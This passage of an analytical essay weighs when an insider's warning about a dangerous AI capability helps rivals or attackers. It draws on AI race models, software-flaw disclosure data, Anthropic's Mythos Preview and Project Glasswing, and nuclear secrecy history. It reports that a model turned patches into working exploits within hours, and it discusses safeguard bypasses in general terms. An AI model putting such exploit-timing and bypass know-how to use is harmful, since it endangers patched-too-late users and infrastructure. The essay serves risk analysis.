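A warning can speed rivals up by no more than the lead time that remains when it is given. If rivals would have the capability in four months anyway, even a complete recipe could save them at most four months. In 2020, a rival that had not grasped the value of larger models might have gone without one for a long time, so a warning then could have shortened the lead by more.

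The intervals in the table, however, begin with a public release, so the remaining lead for an unreleased model is longer. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose the engineer's company reaches its capability in January and releases the model in May, and an open-weight developer matches it in September. The table would show a lag of four months, although the company had a lead of eight months.

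Now suppose the engineer goes to a newspaper in February. If the rival begins work when it hears the news and needs four months, it finishes in June, three months early. If it needs access to the released model, for example to train its own model on that model's answers (distillation), it still finishes in September. If it had already been working at full speed since the previous year, the news makes no difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists research on whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete through distillation and talent. A newspaper article provides neither, although a rival might hire people in response to one.

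As with Zhipu's looped model after the Astra leak, the lag alone cannot show which of these cases is the real one. A better test would be to check whether rivals matched announced capabilities sooner than similar ones that labs kept secret for a while. But outsiders cannot tell when labs reached the secret ones. Labs also do not choose at random what to announce. They may publish what they expect others to find soon, which would make publication seem to speed others up. Shared causes such as better chips and staff who change employers would affect both groups.

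The table also omits the other leading closed labs, which are the rivals that matter most in many insiders' decisions. These labs have more computing power than most open-weight developers and may be only weeks behind. If so, a warning could save them only weeks, but a few weeks could matter more to a lab competing for first place than several months would to a company further behind.

I read these figures as a rough upper range, though they are too uncertain to settle any single case. Learning only that a lab has a stronger version of a familiar skill probably saves well-equipped rivals between nothing and a few months. Learning an unexpected method could save them more, particularly if the lab had planned to keep it secret for a long time. Anthropic's decision to redact METR's evidence but not its general conclusions is consistent with this.

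### A race in which more knowledge means more danger

News of a capability can do harm even if it helps no one build anything, because it may change how much care competitors take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game between teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, each team gets a random capability from a range that starts at zero. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, so safety slows it down, and the fastest team wins. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers depends on their "enmity". At full enmity, they consider it no better than a disaster.

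*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the model's three information conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In each condition, the solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The effect of information is easiest to see with two teams, full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

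If neither team knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% probability of disaster. Each team wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Cutting safety to 0.72 would raise a team's chance of winning to about 52% but lower its expected payoff to about 0.374. Raising safety to 0.78 would also leave the team slightly worse off.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 must divide that between speed and safety. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to its speed when the other team follows the same rule, so it does best by maximizing speed × safety, with 0.6 for each. The winner's capability averages 1.0, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the probability of a disaster is 50%.

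If both teams know both capabilities, the size of the lead limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose it leads by 0.1. If it chose a safety level above 0.1, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety almost to zero, and at full enmity it would. The leader therefore chooses 0.1, and a disaster follows 90% of the time. A leader with an advantage of 1 or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the probability of a disaster is about 52%.

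This matches the paper's surprising result that danger increases as the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Danger also increases with the number of teams. In this example, when teams have no information, adding a third lowers the safety level from 0.75 to 0.5. Lower enmity reduces the danger, because a losing team that would still benefit from its rival's safe victory has less reason to gamble to prevent it.

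But in this example, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capabilities. Also learning about the rival's raises the average danger by only two percentage points. An insider's warning mostly adds to what a lab knows about its rival, since the lab already knows a good deal about its own models.

### When openness makes a race safer

That average effect is small, but individual effects can be large in either direction. A leader with a capability of 1.2 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. The risk rises to 90% if the leader then learns that its rival is at 1.1, and falls to zero if it learns that its rival is at 0.2. The risk stays the same if the rival has exactly half the leader's capability.

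Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that openness lowers the risk between distant rivals and raises it between close ones. Armstrong and colleagues' result therefore need not hold in every race.

The authors also vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a team's chance of winning. They find that under most conditions, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, and usually more dangerous. The race in the example above is as decisive as possible, because any lead guarantees victory. If a small lead improved a team's odds only slightly, a close rival would gain less by cutting safety.

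AI companies probably fall somewhere in between. Being first with a product does not eliminate the competition, as the regular changes at the top of the rankings show. But a lab that expects AI to speed up its own research may think even a short lead could become permanent, and would then behave as though the race were highly decisive.

### Labs that already watch each other

The models compare races in which competitors know nothing about each other with races in which they know everything. Real labs already know a lot about each other. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published the model's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai trained the model by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Competitors therefore learned,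 without any leak, that the capability existed, how strong it was and roughly how Z.ai had achieved it. Two weeks later Z.ai released the weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both paying attention to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within three days with a public warning about open-weight models that have advanced cyber skills. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had tested the model and published an analysis. An insider who told these companies that AI was becoming good at hacking would have told them nothing new. Even the engineer's sentence about the method, which describes rewards on simulated plants, is not very different from what Z.ai said openly.

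Unreleased models are the exception, because labs can test each other's products but have to guess what their competitors are running internally. Disclosing how capable an unreleased model is could show rivals that the race is much closer, or much less close, than they had assumed. The two race models therefore apply best to this kind of disclosure. Most recent insiders have made disclosures of this kind, but without the figures a rival would need to judge the gap.

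Secrecy about internal models can make it harder for labs to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes recent work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance while facing the same risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this setting. One plausible reason is that a firm will not hold back for long if it cannot tell whether the other is doing the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, each team chooses only once, so the teams have no agreement to keep or break, and ignorance looks safer than it might be in practice.

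There is also some evidence against the idea that labs relax when they find that they are far apart. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind made more unsafe choices. If labs behave the same way, news of a rival's large lead could make the lab that is behind more reckless, even if the leader became more careful. The experiment was short and simplified, though, and the risks fell only on the participant who took them. Its main findings also came from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for them.

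Both race models also treat capability as fixed, so information can change what the teams choose but not what they are able to build. Disclosing a method would change both. In the two-team example, suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead, so that the risk of disaster is 50%. If a leaked method improves the other team's capability by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.3, the leader becomes less careful, and the risk rises to 70%.

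In these games only the competitors hear the news, but the engineer's warning would also reach regulators and water utilities. Before a second lab had the capability, regulators could require the labs to take more care, and utilities could replace the vulnerable equipment.

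## When does a warning help people who want to misuse the capability?

Attackers would also hear the engineer's warning about water plants. A warning helps them most when they can use its contents immediately and defenders can't fix the problem quickly. Details about making pathogens are more dangerous than details about software flaws because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

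### What tips the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing it does little harm if attackers would soon have worked it out themselves or got it from each other. But even when the most capable attackers already have the knowledge, publishing it can help the less capable ones. A state intelligence service may already know how to break into a water plant, while the many criminals who would like to hold one to ransom do not.

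Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Any researcher could make that excuse, so they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. That is good advice for a profession setting its norms, but it fits an insider less well. The insider may face the choice only once, and there is less point in hiding a capability that a rival will announce next month.

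Attackers must also be able to use the knowledge, and even knowledge meant for defence can help them. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that got past Grover's own detector were harder to detect afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

A warning doesn't help defenders who already know of the problem. It helps most when a system has many possible weak points and they don't know which one matters. Once warned, they need a fix, and sometimes there isn't a good one. For example, criminals once used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change.

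Finally, the fix has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can repair it for all its visitors at once. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

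Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often make misuse worse, and will do so more often than publishing software flaws. They wrote in 2020, when the main worries were fake text and fake voices. Some of the most worrying AI systems now attack software. Software fixes are often easy to write and computers can install them automatically, so the conclusion may be too pessimistic for warnings about hacking. Shevlane and Dafoe do not weight the factors they list, so the list is not enough to determine who gains more in a particular case. Researchers have measured some of the effects for software.

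### How researchers disclose software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a procedure for telling defenders about a flaw before attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how it usually works:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker (the vendor) or to a coordinator who passes it on.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, and an authorised organisation reserves an identification number for it.
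3. The vendor prepares a fix, often within 90 days, while the researcher keeps the details private.
4. The vendor releases the fix, usually with a public notice describing the flaw.
5. Users install the fix.

Delaying publication of a flaw protects users, and a deadline pressures a vendor that might otherwise ignore the report. But anyone who learns of the flaw early could also exploit it. China requires vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so the state learns of them well before the public does.

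This procedure suits a single flaw in a single product. The engineer knows of something broader, a model that can break into many plants without help. The makers of the control systems can fix the flaws the model uses only if somebody tells them about those flaws, and they cannot fix the model itself.

### What attackers do after a disclosure

Disclosure can turn a rare attack into a common one. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited between 2008 and 2011, before the flaws were disclosed. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

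The victims had almost no defence during those 312 days, so this is not a simple argument for secrecy. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study cannot show how often a disclosure alerts them to one they had missed. They ignore most published flaws. In Mosk's much larger sample of flaws published since 2024, attackers exploited about 1% within three months.

Attackers are much more active when someone has published working attack code as well as a warning about a software flaw. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that attackers exploit flaws with public attack code about 15 times as much as those without. Some of this difference probably arises because researchers and attackers both concentrate on popular software. Timing also seems to matter, since attacks began 98 days earlier on average when somebody released the code before a fix was available.

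Attackers also seem to be getting faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces a widely used measure of how quickly exploited flaws are attacked. The mean time from a flaw's publication to the first public attack code fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in early 2026. Part of this fall is an artefact of the method. The data end on 1 July 2026, so no flaw published that year could show a delay of more than six months, and flaws that attackers exploit later aren't counted.

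Even a fix gives attackers information, because they can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. This used to take experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do it. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the Firefox browser and 21 for Windows, and it produced eight working attacks from each set. The Firefox attacks took about 12 hours in total, and the Windows ones cost $15,700.

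Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's computers. At that pace, the model would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any of the computers received the update. The experiment covered only one stage of an attack, since a real attacker must also choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. The Firefox tests also used only one component of the browser. Still, vendors can no longer count on having weeks to get a fix installed after they release it. Water utilities would have even less protection, because operators often update industrial control systems only during scheduled maintenance.

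### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. On 14 April 2017 it released a batch that included EternalBlue, a working program for breaking into Windows computers over a network. Four weeks later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

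Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after the agency warned the company about the flaw. Xiao and colleagues note that WannaCry struck 59 days after the fix. Many organisations had not installed it, and others were running old versions of Windows for which Microsoft had not made a fix publicly available. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an effective solution existed but had not spread.

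The attack came within a month of the tool's release, whereas the fix had already been public for a month without leading to anything similar. One case cannot prove that the tool made the difference, but it fits Cyentia's figures. With the tool, the attackers didn't have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it. If the engineer published the program that breaks into water plants, attackers would get the same kind of help, possibly before a fix existed.

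The difference between publishing a fix and publishing a tool may now matter less. In 2017, an attacker who had only Microsoft's fix needed skills that few people had to turn it into an attack, whereas someone with a model like Mythos Preview may need only a few thousand dollars.

### Announcing a capability while withholding the model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company instead gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. In June the company added about 150 more, according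 to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a main reason for the restriction was the model's ability to build complete attacks as well as find flaws.

The announcement gave attackers information about the capability's existence and extent, and a little about the method. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws they had found, because nobody had fixed them yet. But they did reveal that:

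- the skill had emerged from general improvements, without special training
- engineers with no security training had obtained working attacks overnight
- a thousand searches of one well-defended operating system had cost less than $20,000 in total.

An attacker could conclude that old and heavily tested software was still worth searching for vulnerabilities, and estimate what a search would cost. The attacker would still need a comparable model to act on this, but open-weight developers were likely to release one within months.

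Defenders who received the model used it heavily. Mosk compared 13 companies and organisations that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic barred from its models. The group with access published about 120% more flaws than it would have if it had followed the Chinese firms' trend, or about 36 more per firm each month. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws. Vendors did not take noticeably longer to fix flaws that outside researchers reported.

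There was no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4% to about 0.5%, but most of that fall could be due to the firms publishing more flaws. A firm that published 29 flaws a month at the old rate would have had about 0.4 exploited. If it then published 65 and attackers still exploited 0.4, the share would fall to 0.6%. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the stronger finding is that publishing twice as many flaws did not lead to more attacks. The study does not show whether users installed the fixes.

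The comparison also suggests that the warning alone had less effect than access to the model. Chinese firms could read Anthropic's announcement, but their disclosures did not rise as much. They work under different disclosure rules and have their own AI tools, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) also says the project prompted many other organisations to check their code with publicly available models. But if access mattered most, an engineer who could give the water utilities only a warning should expect them to achieve less than Microsoft or Google did.

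### The queue of unfixed flaws

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have found it harder to keep up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to such projects, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by 2 November and marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure". Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

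These figures probably make the project look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as were marked fixed in the ledger, and vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

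Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws by November. This is reassuring about the disclosures so far, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands of findings that remain private. A leak of those findings could resemble the Shadow Brokers release, except that many of the flaws would have no fix.

Keeping flaws private does not make them safe indefinitely, because attackers could find them independently. Anthropic's ledger marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck takes as evidence that other people find the same flaws if a report is delayed long enough.

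### Three disclosures about AI

The same factors give different answers for three things an insider might disclose about a model.

| | It finds unknown software flaws | Its safeguards can be bypassed | It helps with pathogen work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn this anyway? | Probably within months, from other models | Often, if the model is public and many people test it | Some states might; most individuals would find the details hard to discover |
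| Could they use it? | Only with a comparable model or details of the flaws | Almost anyone could copy a working bypass | Few people could, because they would still need materials and laboratory skills |
| Is there a fix? | Usually, for each flaw | Often for one bypass, but not for the underlying weakness | Only partial defences |
| How fast can it spread? | From minutes for a website to years for industrial equipment | At once on the lab's servers, but never to every downloaded copy | Months or years for vaccines |

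For software flaws, a public warning about the capability can help defenders considerably, as long as the details of each flaw go to its vendor first.

Whether a warning about weak safeguards helps attackers depends much more on its level of detail. In May, Anthropic said publicly that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. That statement didn't tell attackers how to bypass anything. Publishing a working bypass would help them, because someone with no technical skill could copy it.

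The lab should be told first because it can block that bypass for everyone who uses the model through its servers. But blocking one bypass may leave similar ones open. By October, Anthropic was more confident in its safeguards. The Hacker News reports that they stopped all 50 simulated cyber tasks at the first request when the user had no special permission. This result does not show how the safeguards would perform against someone determined to get around them. If the model's weights are public, the lab cannot make people who have already downloaded them install a fix.

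Attackers now learn little from hearing only that a model helps with pathogen work, because Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly treated this as a serious possibility since 2025. The news can still do harm by drawing attention to biological weapons, just as American concern drew al-Qaeda's attention to them. But it may also lead a lab to restrict the model or a government to prepare. Disclosing details of how the model helps is far more dangerous.

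A software flaw is a mistake that a vendor can correct with a patch. The same patch works on every copy of the program, costs almost nothing to distribute and usually makes the flaw useless against any computer that has installed it. A pathogen exploits the normal workings of the body, which nobody can patch. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, manufacturers have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Even a successful vaccine may protect against only one pathogen, so an attacker could choose another.

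An AI lab can also block dangerous requests, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders. These defences reduce the number of people who can act on the knowledge, but the knowledge stays dangerous as long as someone can get round them. A software vendor can reasonably publish a flaw once most users have installed the fix, but dangerous details about a pathogen may never become safe to publish.

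Shevlane and Dafoe see the same problem in nuclear engineering. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, but would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

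## What did nuclear secrecy hold back, and which warnings did it stop?

Nuclear secrecy kept some technical details from rival states, but spies probably helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb six months to two years sooner. Secrecy could not hide for long that a bomb was possible. In 1945, it also kept the American public from hearing the objections of scientists who had worked on the bomb, when the Soviet government already had much of the design.

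### Szilard's attempt to hide fission results

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and they disliked secrecy in science.

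By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, but only to explain a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi sent Paris a letter about his own fission research that did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

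The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Szilard and Edward Teller talked Fermi into delaying publication. At the end of March their circle proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined.

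Joliot-Curie's group refused. They believed in open science, and they did not expect everyone to keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already made the same discovery. Szilard cabled that the Washington result was different and harmless, but Joliot-Curie replied, "my opinion is to publish now".

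In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart concludes that the French results prompted official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

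The French group had undone an agreement that almost everyone else had accepted. They were not reckless, because they thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away. They thought this because nobody had yet seriously considered separating out uranium-235, the rare form that makes a practical bomb possible. An agreement would also have had to last a long time to achieve much, since the discovery of fission was already public.

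### What the journals held back in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold his group's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The kind of reactor they were planning needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to.

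Later that year German scientists made the same measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That may overstate the importance of one measurement. Wilhelm Hanle, a German physicist, worked out that impurities could have spoiled the carbon result, but army officials still preferred heavy water because purer carbon would have been expensive to make. German leaders also never committed to building a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that when the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. With the right figure for carbon, Germany might have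 built a working reactor but not a bomb.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley reporting the first step of the same process. Its two authors had not seen the connection with fission.

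Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. About two weeks before the paper appeared, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had begun organising a committee to read fission papers before publication. The committee released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Within weeks it controlled everything Americans published on fission, with no government involvement and long before the United States entered the war.

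The timing helped, because Germany was overrunning France and few people still needed persuading. But Breit's plan also addressed some of the objections that had defeated Szilard's. Breit had a position at the National Academy of Sciences, while Szilard had no job. Breit also expected to publish the papers later with their original dates, so the physicists who cooperated would not lose credit for their discoveries. Szilard had suggested extra pay to compensate young physicists for the sacrifice. According to APS News (2024), the army wanted in 1946 to release wartime research that would not endanger national security.

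Some important work was already public. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published a paper on how to calculate critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the paper prompted two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, to make their own calculation, which gave ten kilograms.

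### What Flerov learned from the missing papers

Soviet scientists learned from American papers and also from the halt in their publication. In February 1941 the scientist V.A. Maslov told the Soviet defence commissar that recent research, most of it foreign, suggested a chain reaction was feasible (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). A year later Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

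The Americans had also ignored Flerov's own discovery. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flerov had worked out that a project existed, but nothing about its methods. Stalin ordered a small research project that September. Flerov's letter may have helped, but the government had better evidence by then. Soviet spies had supplied a British report on the bomb and news of German research, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

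Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but too few to hide the drop in publications from a specialist. Censors can avoid revealing themselves this way by acting before a subject attracts attention, or by letting enough routine work appear that nobody notices what is missing. Both were hard by 1940, when every nuclear laboratory knew about fission.

### A warning that helped start a weapons programme

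Szilard also tried telling one powerful reader instead of everyone. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had written to President Roosevelt, warning that a chain reaction in uranium might soon lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. This was a restricted disclosure at the level of existence, or strictly of possibility, since nobody had built anything yet.

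Einstein's letter got the government's attention, but the committee Roosevelt set up did very little. In April 1940 it was still leaving secrecy to the physicists. It took a much more specific estimate to move the government to act. In the MAUD Report, completed in July 1941, British scientists estimated that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that Britain could have one within two to three years. Roosevelt heard their conclusions in October and told his advisers to explore the idea.

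The letter warned the government without helping Germany, as a restricted disclosure is supposed to. But that government went on to build the weapon. Einstein later said that he would not have signed if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. An insider who tells a government about a dangerous AI capability today could likewise find that officials want it for themselves.

### The objections of 1945

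By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some of the scientists who had built the bomb to deter the Germans did not want the government to use it on Japan. Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. According to the Nuclear Museum, Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman.

In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and their chairman, James Franck, completed the Franck Report. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy other countries' trust in the United States and start an arms race. They also argued that secrecy would not prevent an arms race, because Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years. Franck took the report to Washington, but it is unclear whether the secretary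 of war ever read it. Days later the government's four scientific advisers, who included Fermi, said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard then organised a petition to Truman, which about 70 project scientists signed in July. He sent it through official channels, and it did not reach the president before the bombing of Hiroshima. When Szilard asked to publish it afterwards, the army classified it as secret. The Franck Report appeared in 1946, after censors had removed some passages.

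These warnings contained no bomb design, but publishing them before Hiroshima would have revealed to Japan and the Soviet Union that the United States was building a bomb. That was a serious objection to publication, but it no longer applied to the petition after the bombing, when everyone knew the bomb existed. By then the army was protecting the government from an embarrassing argument more than protecting a military secret.

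Stalin knew more about the bomb than American voters or most members of Congress did, because Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July, with an expected force of five kilotons. The test took place on 16 July.

A committee of Truman's advisers had also recommended officially telling Stalin that the United States was working on a bomb, but at Potsdam in July Truman mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that a franker statement might have made relations less poisonous, though he believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

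### What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

Soviet leaders had detailed secret information for years before they gave the bomb priority. The MAUD Report reached Moscow in October 1941, when German troops were advancing on the city. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Even in May 1945, he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked to add only about 400 people to Kurchatov's laboratory.

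Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a similar account of how the bombing changed Soviet thinking. It adds that Fuchs had reported an American plan to use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded. Holloway, however, has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of such a plan. If Fuchs did report it, that is further evidence that even accurate secret reports influenced Soviet leaders less than the bombing did.

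In the late 1940s many scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *Why spy?* that this is right if secrecy is meant to preserve a monopoly for ever. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, wanted only to make rivals spend more time and money, partly by hiding the many practical tricks his engineers had learned.

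### The Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves allowed Smyth to describe in outline which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought newspapers would soon reveal them anyway. Smyth left out the engineering details. Critics replied that the outline was the most useful part, since anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way.

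The outline could have saved a rival some mistakes. The Americans had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and one process later proved far better than the others. But Holloway says the Soviet project, like the American one, pursued every route at once, so it may not have used the outline to drop any of them. The New York Review of Books says only that Soviet scientists benefited from both public and secret information when choosing between methods. There is no accepted estimate of how much time the Smyth Report saved them.

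The report also shows how hard it is to withdraw a detail. The army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence revealing that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the large American reactors from working. The editors cut this sentence from the version that Princeton University Press published in September, but it appeared in the Russian translation. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Soviets had compared the two editions. The cut may have drawn their attention to the problem.

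### What Fuchs gave away

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked from August 1944 until 1946 at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bombs. In 1950 he confessed to spying for the Soviet Union since 1942, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*.

Fuchs's most useful information concerned plutonium. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can set off the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. The Americans solved this with implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium very quickly from all sides. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test yet, so they could not have measured the problem themselves. Fuchs told them about it and described the bomb in detail. Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that he and Kurchatov copied the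 American design because Stalin's government wanted a bomb quickly. They tested the copy on 29 August 1949.

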